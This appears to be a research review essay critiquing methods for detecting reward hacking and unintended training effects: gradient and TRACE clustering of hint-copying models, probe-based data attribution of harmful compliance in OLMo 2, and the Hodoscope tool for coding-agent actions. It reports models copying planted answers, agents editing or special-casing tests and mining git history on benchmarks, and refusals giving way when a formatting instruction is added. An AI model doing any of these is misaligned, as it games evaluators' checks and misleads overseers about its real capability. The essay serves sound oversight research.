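| Logic | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The gaps are large, but the monitors were Qwen2.5 models with 72 or 32 billion parameters, while GPT-5.3 named the clusters. A stronger monitor would probably have done better, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that theirs is the best possible. TRACE was also at a disadvantage on logic, since its inventors warn that it is poorly suited to multiple-choice questions.

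The scores are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't specify whether F1 measures success at finding hacks or at finding honest responses. One analysis of the logic problems included 226 hacks and 32 honest responses. Calling every response a hack would give an F1 of 0.93 for finding hacks, higher than the method's 0.83 at that checkpoint. A score of 0.83 for finding honest responses would be impressive.

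Comparing representations gives better evidence that gradients help. At the first three mathematics checkpoints, clustering text embeddings gave F1 scores of 0.58, 0.58 and 0.50. Clustering activations from the same five layers gave 0.65, 0.66 and 0.61, and clustering gradients gave 0.77, 0.76 and 0.67.

In the same comparison, a linear classifier trained on labeled activations scored only 0.49. Wang and colleagues conclude that such a classifier can't detect reward hacking. But k-means with two clusters, which also divides the data with a straight boundary, scored 0.65 on the same activations. The linear classifier could have used the same boundary, so something probably went wrong in its training or scoring.

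They also checked whether the clusters might reflect length, which is unlikely because hacks and honest responses had similar numbers of characters, words and sentences. Difficulty is a more worrying confound, and they don't report checking for it. By definition, the honest responses are to problems that the model can solve despite a wrong hint, and these are presumably easier. Responses to problems the model can solve may have different gradients from responses to problems it can't, whether or not the model used the hint.

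### Choosing and naming the clusters

On mathematics at step 10, some other clustering algorithms did about as well as k-means with two clusters (0.75). A Gaussian mixture model, which fits a bell-shaped cloud to each cluster, scored 0.758 with four clusters, and hierarchical clustering scored 0.754 with four. The paper's text attributes the best score to a mixture with two clusters, but its table lists four. HDBSCAN and two versions of spectral clustering all scored exactly 0.5651, so they very likely produced the same grouping, perhaps by putting everything in one cluster.

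Two clusters may also be too few. On the logic problems, a t-SNE map showed roughly two groups at step 10 and three at step 25, where F1 was lower. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to forcing three groups into two clusters. They don't identify the third group, which might be the most interesting part of the map for someone looking for unknown goals.

The judge that names the clusters overestimates how many responses are honest, as the earlier programming results showed. On mathematics at step 20, it labeled 31% of the central responses in the hacking cluster honest, while the counterfactual test put the honest share of that cluster at 4.5%. Part of the gap may be because the judge read only the 16 most central responses. It still ranked the two clusters correctly at every checkpoint on both tasks. The ranking could fail if a model learned to hide its hacks perfectly, because the two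 clusters would then read equally well.

The clusters were good enough to improve training. Wang and colleagues sampled correct answers from a partly corrupted mathematics model and used each detector to select which ones to train it on further. Of the answers that Gradient Fingerprint selected, 88% passed the counterfactual test, compared with 71% for TRACE. Training on Gradient Fingerprint's selection raised the model's accuracy without usable hints from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 35.0% for TRACE and 32.0% for random selection. A model trained from the start without hints reached 48.4%, so the filter recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

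### When nearly every response is a hack

The collapse in F1 on mathematics came at step 20, when 92% of responses were hacks. A simplified case shows where the tendency that Wang and colleagues blame, for k-means to make clusters of similar size, comes from. K-means looks for the split that removes the most spread, measured in squared distance. Suppose hacks and honest responses lie a distance $D$ apart, and both also vary by topic in another direction, following a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a share $q$ of the responses are honest, separating them from the hacks removes $q(1-q)D^2$ of spread per response. Splitting all the responses down the middle by topic removes $2\sigma^2/\pi$. K-means therefore prefers the split we want only if

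$$D>\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\,q(1-q)}}$$

With equal numbers of honest and reward-hacking solutions, $D$ must be more than $1.6\sigma$. This threshold rises to $2.9\sigma$ if 8% of the solutions are honest, and to $8.0\sigma$ if 1% are.

Wang and colleagues consider the late failure less important in practice, since developers want to catch hacking before most responses are hacks. But the formula gives the same result when 8% of responses are hacks as when 8% are honest. K-means should therefore perform just as poorly at the beginning, when hacks are rare, and with any hidden goal that seldom affects behaviour.

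It is less clear that this happened at step 20. If k-means had split the responses into random halves, F1 would have been 0.65 for finding hacks and 0.14 for finding honest responses, so the reported 0.16 looks like a score for finding honest responses with a nearly useless split. But in the counterfactual results for the same checkpoint, one cluster was 47% honest and the other was 4.5% honest. Since 8% of responses were honest overall, the first cluster could hold only about 8% of the responses. Such a split would be quite useful, with an F1 of about 0.48 for honest responses or 0.95 for hacks. These figures can't all be right unless they come from different sets of responses.

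### TRACE

TRACE reduces each response to a single number. It assumes that cheating takes less effort than solving the problem, so a model that cheats should know its answer early, however long it goes on reasoning. To test this, Wang, Joshi and colleagues cut the reasoning off at various points and force the model to answer immediately. For mathematics they sample five answers at each point and record the share that earn the reward. The TRACE score is the area under the resulting curve:

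$$\text{TRACE}=\int_0^1 \bar R(t)\,dt$$

where $\bar R(t)$ is the average reward when the model has seen only the first fraction $t$ of its reasoning. Suppose we cut at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. A model that copies a hint might earn 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which gives a score of 0.975 if we join the points with straight lines. A model that works out the answer might earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, which gives 0.325.

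The researchers flag a response as reward hacking if it scores higher than the model's average before training. In one of their own mathematics tests, this reached an F1 near 1.0, much better than in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. But two choices made that test easier. It began only once the hacking model was earning more reward than a model trained without hints, and its honest group included responses to prompts that had no hint.

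In a separate case study, the researchers used clustering to find a loophole rather than to flag responses. They put the answer in about 25% of the training problems, all from one source. Once the model had learned to cheat, they ran k-means with two clusters on the TRACE scores and asked a language model to compare the problems and responses in each. The language model correctly identified the problem number as the loophole. When they grouped the responses by a monitor's verdicts instead, it didn't find the loophole.

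This comes close to what one would want from clustering, since the scores contain no information about problem numbers. But the prompt revealed much of the answer by stating that hacking cases "typically have hints at the beginning of questions/prompts" and asking the language model to look for hints. The clusters concentrated the hinted problems enough for a reader to confirm a suspicion, but someone facing an unknown loophole wouldn't know what to put in the prompt.

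Splitting a single score into two clusters also amounts to choosing a cut-off halfway between the cluster averages. Anything that lets a model answer early will raise the score. Wang, Joshi and colleagues mention *overthinking* as an example, where a model keeps reasoning about an easy problem after it knows the answer. Two unrelated loopholes would end up in the same high-scoring cluster, and researchers could tell them apart only by reading the traces afterwards.

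### Two goals or two ways of getting an answer?

Both clusters could come from a model whose only goal was reward. The same model wrote the responses in both, and both kinds earned the reward. A model with that goal would have reason to solve the problems it found easy and copy the answer to the rest, so the clusters don't establish that it was trying to solve the problem in one and get the reward in the other.

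An experiment by Wang, Joshi and colleagues fits this account. They disguised the hint as a calculation, for example by writing 3×3+3 instead of 12. The model took longer to learn to cheat when the calculation needed more steps, but it eventually learned to in every case. It seems to have learned whichever method was easier to discover. This doesn't require a goal beyond what training rewarded, and may not require a goal at all.

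A model whose goal was to give correct answers might also have copied the hint, since the problem number had always been right. The counterfactual test can't distinguish this model from one whose goal is reward, because both would copy a wrong number. An experiment could separate them by keeping the number correct but telling the model that the answer key contains an error and the grader will reward a different number. The instructions also provide a little evidence about the model's goal, since the mathematics prompts told it to solve the problem itself without cheating and it copied anyway. Obeying the user was evidently not its overriding goal.

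Clean, meaningful clusters don't necessarily reflect different goals. In older work on poisoned data, Chen and colleagues found clusters that separated real speed-limit signs from stop signs with stickers, but the network only labels pictures, and there is little reason to think it has a different goal for each kind of sign. They also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with pictures of 4, 5 and 6. The two clusters separated the poison from the rest but did not separate 7, 8 and 9 from one another, probably because training had never required the network to tell those digits apart. Similarly, if training never requires a language model to distinguish being right from being rewarded, its gradients may not separate the two either.

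A goal should show up in more than one kind of task. Wang and colleagues clustered each task separately and don't report whether hacks in mathematics resemble hacks in programming. One could train a single model on all three tasks and cluster its responses together. If copied mathematics answers grouped with copied programs, the two might share only the habit of copying from the prompt. It would be more interesting if the copied mathematics answers grouped with lucky guesses on the logic problems, where there was nothing to copy.

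## Behaviour changes found in the training of OLMo 2

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied an ordinary training run, whereas in most of the reward-hacking experiments researchers had planted the hints that the models learned to exploit. Xiao and Aranguri compared two versions of OLMo 2, an openly released family of language models, and grouped the differences together with the training examples that might have caused them. Nobody had planted the behaviour they found, so the criticism that planted behaviours are too easy to detect doesn't apply.

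### Preference training

The earlier version had been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where a model learns to imitate example answers. The later one had also been through *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses pairs of answers. Each training pair consists of a prompt $x$, an accepted response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. Training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

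where $\pi_0$ is the SFT model, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. At the start the two models are the same and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. It falls as the accepted response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

The formula has no term for the reason behind a preference. If accepted responses tend to be longer, the model can lower its loss by writing longer answers, whether or not anyone wanted that. According to Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops OLMo, hundreds of thousands of such preferences determine which behaviours training strengthens and which it suppresses.

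OLMo 2's preference data contained 378,341 pairs. The developers collected answers to each prompt from models in a pool of 20, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The highest-graded answer became the accepted response, and one of the others, chosen at random, became the rejected response. If GPT-4o graded a harmful answer above a refusal, the pair would teach OLMo 2 to give the harmful answer.

### Two kinds of vector

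Suppose the SFT model answers a prompt $p$ with $r_0$ and the DPO model answers it with $r_1$. Let $\bar a(p,r)$ be the SFT model's average activation over the tokens of response $r$ when it reads $p$ followed by $r$. The *behaviour-change vector* is

$$v_{\text{behaviour}}=\bar a(p,r_1)-\bar a(p,r_0)$$

and the *datapoint vector* for a training pair $d$ is

$$v_d=\bar a(p_d,y_d^+)-\bar a(p_d,y_d^-)$$

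The first vector points from the old answer to the new one, and the second points from the rejected response to the accepted one. Xiao and Aranguri assume that training on a pair pushes the model roughly along the pair's datapoint vector. If so, the pairs most likely to have caused a behaviour change are those whose vectors point the same way as the change.

The SFT model processes all the responses, including the DPO model's, so the vectors describe differences between texts as the SFT model represents them. If DPO changed the model's reason for giving an answer but not the answer's wording, the behaviour-change vector would be zero. The method is therefore unsuitable for this case, which is one of the hardest cases of a hidden goal.

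### How a block appears

Xiao and Aranguri calculate the cosine similarity between every behaviour-change vector and every datapoint vector. This gives a matrix with a row for each test prompt and a column for each training pair. Here is an invented example with three of each:

| | Pair A: accepted response is an insult | Pair B: accepted response is longer | Pair C: accepted response is a cruel joke |
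|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1: asks for a hurtful message | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Prompt 2: "hello" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Prompt 3: asks for a false rumour | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Hierarchical clustering with Ward's criterion treats each row as a list of three numbers. The squared distance between rows 1 and 3 is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03, compared with 0.77 between rows 1 and 2 and 0.66 between rows 2 and 3. Merging two single rows adds half their squared distance to the spread within clusters, so the algorithm merges rows 1 and 3 first. Clustering the columns separately merges A and C first, for the same reason. Putting merged rows and columns next to each other gives:

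| | Pair A | Pair C | Pair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The numbers are the same, but the four high ones now form a block in the top left corner. A person can read the prompts and pairs in the block and guess that the accepted insults and cruel jokes taught the model to write hurtful things. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in pair A would reverse its vector and change its column to −0.5, −0.1 and −0.6. A block of strongly negative numbers therefore contains pairs that should have taught the model the opposite of what it learned.

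### Four groups

For the main analysis, Xiao and Aranguri drew 350 test prompts at random from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and 350 random training pairs. To make the map easier to read, they kept only rows and columns with at least one similarity above 0.4. They then picked out four groups by eye:

| Group | Change from SFT to DPO | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
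| Formatting | Section titles in bold | Accepted response has more bold text |
| Verbosity | Longer replies to short greetings | Accepted response is longer |
| Harmful compliance | Refusal becomes compliance | Accepted response complies, rejected one refuses |
| Correct refusals | Refusal becomes compliance | Accepted response refuses, rejected one complies |

The last two groups concern the same change in behaviour, but the training pairs in one encourage it and those in the other discourage it, so the four groups represent three behaviours.

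The researchers checked the first two changes with fresh responses. On 500 random prompts, the DPO model used an average of 6.1 bold markers per response and the SFT model used 1.1. On 16 short greetings, the DPO model's replies averaged about 34 tokens and the SFT model's about 20. These differences confirm that the behaviours changed during DPO, but they don't show that the training pairs in the groups caused the changes.

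The 0.4 filter may also have removed a behaviour from the map if thousands of pairs each pushed the model slightly towards it, because none of those pairs need be very similar to the resulting change.

### Harmful requests with a formatting instruction

Xiao and Aranguri followed up one behaviour in detail. The DPO model refuses a harmful request but sometimes complies when the user adds a harmless instruction about form, such as a 50-word limit or a formal tone. They measured this on 120 such requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, with 100 responses to each, and used GPT-5-mini to judge which responses were harmful. With the added instruction, 7.6% of the DPO model's responses were harmful. Without it the rate was low, and the SFT model's rate was near zero either way. A larger, 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 gave harmful responses 25% of the time with the instruction and almost never without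 it.

Individual prompts vary widely around the average. For one request to spread false information about a competitor, adding a 50-word limit raised the rate from 0% to 95%. A standard safety test would probably miss this, because it would include the harmful request without the word limit.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* credits its clustering method with finding this behaviour. But the blog version says that the researchers first found it through the distinctive format of such prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and that they don't claim clustering alone would find it again. The harmful-compliance group mixes requests with and without a formatting instruction, so someone reading it for the first time would learn that DPO had weakened the model's refusals, but might not notice the formatting instruction's role.

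### Editing the data and retraining

To find the source of the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri had Grok 4.1 write 8,000 harmful requests. They kept the 150 for which only the DPO model gave a harmful response, and only when the request included a formatting instruction. They then averaged the behaviour-change vectors of these requests at layer 20. Adding the average to the SFT model's activations raised its rate of harmful responses from 0% to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction, but had little effect on requests without one.

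They then ranked all 378,341 training pairs by similarity to this vector. In one experiment they removed the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated DPO from the SFT model. In another they kept the pairs but switched the accepted and rejected responses. They did the same with random pairs, with pairs that a gradient-based method ranked highest, and with pairs whose accepted response a model judge rated as much more toxic than the rejected one. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after retraining, compared with 7.6% for the unmodified data:

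| Ranking method | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Gradients | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Model judge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Averaged vector | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that best matched the vector reduced harmful responses by 63%, and switching them reduced harmful responses by 78%. The second figure somewhat overstates the method's effect, because switching 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate of harmful responses, to 5.0%. Random switching probably weakens everything DPO teaches and leaves the model closer to the SFT version, which refused more. Other tests fit this explanation. After random switching, the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 72.5% to 68.5%, and it refused 10.8% of harmless requests, up from 6.8%. The SFT model scored 53.8% on the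 mathematics problems and refused 14.4% of the harmless requests.

The differences between ranking methods are less certain than the overall reduction. Removing 12,000 random pairs gave a rate of 8.2% and removing 30,000 gave 6.7%, although neither should matter much. The reported margins of error, about half a point or less, cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs, which can be large. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) reports that three small models trained with identical settings apart from the random seed showed a planted behaviour on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts. That experiment used reinforcement learning, so its spread may not carry over to DPO. Still, a gap as small as the one between 2.9% and 3.6% could easily be chance, while a fall from 7.6% to 2.9% is much harder to explain that way.

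### Why retraining is better evidence than matching labels

If Xiao and Aranguri had only compared their groups with labels, a high score would have been unsurprising, because an insulting response resembles an insulting training response whether or not the model learned from it. Retraining changes the supposed cause and measures the effect, and the random pairs show how much of that effect comes from changing any 30,000 pairs. Swapping the hint tests the cause of a mathematics answer in the same way.

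However, the experiment tests the averaged vector, which the researchers built after they had found the behaviour and knew what triggered it, and not the clustering. They could have tested the clustering by averaging the vectors of the prompts in the harmful-compliance group, ranking the training pairs by similarity to that average and retraining, without using what they knew about formatting instructions. They don't report doing this, or retraining to test the formatting and verbosity groups. They say each intervention requires a full DPO run, so they preferred to study one behaviour thoroughly.

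The other groups might not pass. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove seven behaviours from OLMo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, by filtering its supervised training data. They ranked examples in several ways, including a variant of the activation method, and removed the top 10% or 25%. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing random examples. Even deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't make the model use bold in fewer answers. They suspect that the model already had many of these habits before fine-tuning, and that almost any assistant-style training brings them out. Refusal was the clear exception, which fits Xiao and Aranguri's success.

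Preference data may be easier to edit. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model on OLMo 3's preference pairs. Some of their filters brought bold text and other formatting back to roughly the SFT level, but a filter aimed at one style often reduced the others too. So the pairs in the OLMo 2 formatting group may well have caused the change, although the cause could be a preference for decorated answers that is broader than the group's name suggests.

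### Do the groups come back?

Xiao and Aranguri repeated the clustering on eight new samples, each with 500 prompts and 500 training pairs. They reviewed the maps by hand and report that the same four groups kept appearing. The groups are therefore not an accident of one sample, but Xiao and Aranguri knew which groups to look for, and they gave no numerical score for how closely the groups matched. A reviewer who hadn't seen the first map would have been a better check.

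They also applied the method to OLMo 3, where one group contained harmful role-play requests. They ran each prompt in this group 50 times on both the SFT and DPO versions of the model. The SFT model gave harmful responses 39.3% of the time, and the DPO model 70.0%. Since these were new responses, the difference can't be due to one lucky or unlucky answer per prompt.

Bhalla and colleagues found similar pairs in OLMo 3's preference data using a different method. They clustered sparse autoencoder features by how the features varied across the data, and looked for clusters that were more active in accepted responses than in rejected ones. In some of the pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful request. They also predicted from the data alone how the feature clusters would change in training, and these predictions closely matched the changes they measured afterwards, with an $R^2$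 of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit).

Their approach also found much rarer changes. One prompt group involved fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, and DPO made the model more likely to write it. According to Bhalla and colleagues, such groups often make up about 0.1% of the data. A random sample of 350 pairs has only a 5% chance of including at least two pairs from a group that size, and a sample of 500 has a 9% chance. The maps of OLMo 2 could therefore show common effects of training but would usually miss rare ones.

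Finding and removing a rare group also doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will disappear. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out the preference pairs for the fish stories, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write them. They found many more examples in the earlier SFT data, and suggest that other preference pairs amplified what the model had already learned from it.

### An objective or contaminated data?

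Xiao and Aranguri attribute the harmful compliance to contaminated data, meaning pairs in which GPT-4o preferred compliance when it should have preferred refusal. The retraining results support this, as does the uneven distribution of the highest-ranked pairs among the 20 models that wrote the responses. Among the accepted responses from InternLM-2.5-20B, 1.87% were in the top 3,000, compared with 0.79% for the whole dataset. Removing every pair involving any of the four most over-represented models lowered the harmful rate to 2.3%. But this removed at least a quarter of the data, and the researchers don't report what happens when the same amount is removed at random.

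Whether a pair is contaminated also depends on what one thinks the model should do. In one of the five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response is a poem that mocks a public figure's appearance. In one of the five lowest-ranked, it is a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. Many people would want the model to write both the poem and the critique. Clustering can group such pairs, but someone still has to decide which response was right.

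Even if the data was contaminated, the model may still have learned an objective. GPT-4o may tend to give high grades to bold titles, longer greetings and compliance with carefully specified requests. A model that had learned to aim for high grades would show all three, but the matrix would split them into separate groups, just as clustering responses would split up the 52 quirks in the auditing game. The matrix would look much the same if the model had picked up three unrelated habits.

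The simpler explanation seems more likely here, since the data contain direct examples of each behaviour, which the model could imitate without any general aim. One test would be to find a behaviour that GPT-4o rewards but that is absent from the preference pairs, and check whether DPO makes OLMo 2 do it more often. Another would be to remove the harmful-compliance pairs and see whether bold text and long greetings also become less common. If they didn't, that would suggest separate habits. The researchers tested the retrained models on mathematics, following instructions and refusing harmless requests, but don't report changes in formatting or verbosity.

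## Groups of actions taken by coding agents

Xiao and Aranguri found changes in OLMo 2's behaviour by comparing two versions of the model. Zhong and colleagues make a similar comparison between groups of runs by coding agents. Their tool, Hodoscope, maps the agents' individual actions and highlights those that are much more common in one group than in the others. A person then reads some of the highlighted actions and decides whether anything is wrong with them. This method doesn't require a list of misbehaviours, but it assumes that misbehaviour is more common in some groups than in others. For example, one model may exploit a loophole that other models miss, or only one of the benchmarks may have a loophole.

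### Summaries that leave out the codebase

Hodoscope embeds the short summaries described at the start instead of the raw records, to keep actions from grouping by codebase. GPT-5.2 writes these summaries.

Suppose one agent reads twenty lines of a file in Django, a web framework, and another does the same in SymPy, a mathematics library. The raw records of these two actions have few words in common, while the records of reading and editing a Django file may have most of their words in common. When the actions are summarized, both reads become something like "read a range of lines from a source file", and the edit gets a different summary. GPT-5.2 is also instructed not to repeat unusual nouns from a command's output, because these nouns alone can create groups.

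Zhong and colleagues refined the instructions on 19 hand-picked actions, none of which involved cheating, until similar actions from different codebases had similar embeddings. They therefore decided in advance which actions count as similar, although nobody labelled any of them good or bad. That decision could hide an important distinction. If one agent reads a project's history to understand a fault and another reads it to copy the repair, the summaries of these actions may differ only in the line about purpose, which is a guess.

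### The density difference

After t-SNE has given every action a position on a flat map, Hodoscope estimates how densely each group of runs fills each part of it. It places a small bell-shaped bump on each of the group's actions, adds the bumps up and scales the total volume to 1. If $\hat f_g(p)$ is the resulting density of group $g$ at point $p$, and there are $K$ groups, the density difference is

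$$\Delta_g(p)=\hat f_g(p)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p)$$

It is the group's density minus the average density of the other groups. In an invented example, three models took 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 actions. Each kind of action fills a region of area 1 evenly, so a model's density there equals the share of its actions that are of that kind.

| Region of the map | Model A | Model B | Model C | Difference for A |
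|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from the project's history | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.015 | +0.05 |
| Reading source files | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| Running tests | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

Models A and C both copied 60 times, but copying was a much larger share of A's work. A read files five times as often as it copied, but this doesn't stand out because the other models read files just as much.

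A reviewer can click on the highlighted regions or follow a suggested reading order. The order starts with the action that has the largest density difference. After that, each remaining action $i$ gets the score

$$\text{score}(i)=w_i\cdot\min_{j\in S}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$$

where $S$ is the set of actions already chosen, $x_i$ is the action's position on the map, and the weight $w_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the density difference. Suppose the first choice came from the copying region. Another action in that region, with a weight of 1 but only 0.1 away, scores 0.1. An action in a second distinctive region, with a weight of 0.5 and a distance of 2, scores 1.0 and comes next. The reviewer therefore sees different kinds of unusual action early on, instead of twenty examples of the same kind.

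### A new flaw in Commit0

Zhong and colleagues tried the tool on about 63,000 actions from three sets of runs. The first set came from Commit0, a benchmark that removes most of the code from real software projects and has an agent rewrite it. The projects' version history still contained the original code. When the researchers compared 15 models, a group of actions that involved reading this history stood out for MiniMax-M2.5, which had been finding the original code and copying it.

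Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, reports what happened when OpenHands, the company that had run the evaluations, removed the history and ran them again:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Seconds before | Seconds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 | 1,404 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 | 2,947 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 | 1,079 |
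| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 | 1,033 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 | 2,921 |

Like retraining OLMo 2 without the suspect data, this tests the cause directly. The result for MiniMax-M2.5 is convincing because its score fell by more than half and its runs took nearly four times as long.

The other drops are harder to interpret. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, so there were apparently 16 tasks. MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved tasks to three, and the other three models each lost two, which could be chance for any one model. Neubig suggests these models also used the history to some degree. This is plausible because all four scores fell, but the table covers only five of the 15 models. DeepSeek's runs also became faster after the fix, which is odd if copying had been saving it time.

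### Two rediscoveries

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests for existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written specification. Agents were told to follow the specification, so they could pass only by cheating. On tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected result was wrong and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. The cheating took four forms: editing the tests, writing code that recognises particular tests, keeping track of earlier calls so that the same input gives different results, and changing comparisons so that they always succeed.

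For Hodoscope, the two groups were GPT-5's runs on the original tasks and its runs on the impossible ones. The researchers found the first three forms of cheating, as separate groups, after reading 12 actions. Zhong and colleagues describe this test as blind, but two of them co-wrote the earlier paper and would have recognised the cheating more easily than a newcomer.

All three groups plausibly serve the single aim of passing the tests, so grouping actions again separates methods that share an aim. The evidence for that aim comes from the design of the tasks, in which an agent can pass only by putting the tests ahead of the specification. But the aim doesn't have to be a lasting goal. In the original ImpossibleBench experiments, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating on short programming problems from 92% to 1% with stricter instructions. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory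 tests, letting it stop and ask for a human reduced cheating from 54% to 9%. A model determined to pass whatever its instructions or options would presumably have kept cheating.

The third set of runs, from the first evaluation of a model called iQuest-Coder-V1, contained the known SWE-bench loophole described at the start because the evaluation had used outdated software. Compared with four other models, iQuest had a distinctive group of actions in which it consulted the projects' history, although these made up only 79 of its 4,006 actions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, guards against this problem by deleting all history from after the original fault report before each run, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

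### Rank of the first confirmed case

Zhong and colleagues don't score the groups against labels with purity or ARI. They measure how many actions a reviewer has to read, in the suggested order, before reaching one that breaks a fixed rule:

- For Commit0, the rule matches actions that exploit the project's history. It matches 163 of MiniMax-M2.5's 940 actions, or 17.3%.
- For ImpossibleBench, it matches edits to test files, which are 297 of 26,375 actions, or 1.1%.
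- For SWE-bench, it matches commands that display the project's history, which are 132 of iQuest's 4,006 actions, or 3.3%.

The ImpossibleBench rule counts only one of the four forms of cheating, so a reviewer might find another form earlier than the measure suggests. The SWE-bench rule counts every look at the history, including any innocent ones, so its first "confirmed" case might not be an exploit.

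The table gives average ranks over ten repetitions, each with a random half of the actions and a new map. Lower is better.

| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Weaker summariser and embedder | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
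| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

One can check the last row by calculation. If $m$ of $N$ actions match the rule and the order is random, the first match appears on average at position $(N+1)/(m+1)$. For half of the ImpossibleBench actions this is about 13,189/149.5 = 88, close to the measured 91. The full method reduces the reading by a factor of 6 to 23.

These ranks apply within one group that the researchers had already chosen. A reviewer who didn't know which of the 15 models on Commit0 to suspect would have to read actions from all of them, whatever the method. On ImpossibleBench and SWE-bench, the first 20 actions contained only 1.2 and 1.3 matches on average, because the reading order is designed to move on to other regions. A reviewer would therefore have to recognise the problem from a single action or open that action's neighbours on the map.

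### What clustering does without a comparison

HDBSCAN did worse than the full method on all three sets and worse than random order on SWE-bench, even though the researchers had tuned it on the labels. They used it to cluster the other groups' actions, then ranked the target group's actions by how poorly each one fitted those clusters. An exploit that an agent repeats 79 times and a strange command that it issues once may both fit poorly, and this ranking cannot use the repetition to put the exploit first. Hodoscope instead favours regions where the target group is dense and the others are sparse.

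This tests HDBSCAN as an outlier detector, so it doesn't show that HDBSCAN would fail to put the exploits in a cluster. A fairer test of clustering would cluster all the actions together and rank the clusters by how unevenly the groups contribute to them. The researchers don't report such a test.

The row "without comparing groups" gives a better idea of what clustering alone can do. This method sends the reviewer to the densest parts of the target group's own map, which is roughly what someone would do with clusters and nothing to compare them with. It did about as well as the full method on Commit0 and SWE-bench. On ImpossibleBench, the average rank worsened from 4 to 62, with a standard deviation of 72, presumably because the densest regions there were ordinary work. The evidence for comparing groups rather than just reading the biggest clusters therefore comes mainly from ImpossibleBench.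 Ignoring density altogether was worse than random order in all three cases, because it tends to put isolated actions at the edges of the map first.

Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, where leaving them out raised the rank from 3 to 31. The quality of the models that produced the summaries and embeddings mattered much less. GPT-4o-mini and an embedding model from 2024 did about as well as the newer defaults.

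The map may also mislead reviewers. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that adding the same constant to every squared distance in a dataset leaves its t-SNE maps unchanged. Suppose the squared distance between two items is 1 if they belong to the same group and 4 if they don't. The silhouette score is 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance lowers the score to 0.015, but t-SNE can still draw the same two well-separated groups. This is tolerable for Hodoscope, because a reviewer who opens a spurious group only wastes a few minutes. Bergam and colleagues also observed that t-SNE often places extreme outliers inside ordinary clusters. This is more worrying, because it could hide the rare actions that a reviewer most needs to see.

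### When every group behaves the same way

If all the groups misbehave equally often, the density difference is zero and the misbehaviour doesn't stand out. Partial sharing does less damage. Suppose a group performs an action with density $d$, $m$ of the $K-1$ other groups do so equally often, and the rest never do. Then

$$\Delta_g=d\left(1-\frac{m}{K-1}\right)$$

Commit0 included 14 models besides MiniMax-M2.5. If the four of them in Neubig's table had copied as often as MiniMax-M2.5, its density difference would still have been 71% of what it would have been if no other model had copied. If all 14 had copied that often, the difference would have been zero.

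An analyst can then try a different comparison, because Zhong and colleagues let users group runs by model, task, score or any other recorded property. If every model copied from the history on Commit0, comparing Commit0 with benchmarks that have no such history might still reveal the copying. But to choose a comparison, the analyst has to guess where the behaviour is absent. A hidden goal that a model pursues on every task would show up only in a comparison with a different model or an earlier version of the same one. If ordinary training gave every available model the same goal, there might be no model without it to use for comparison.

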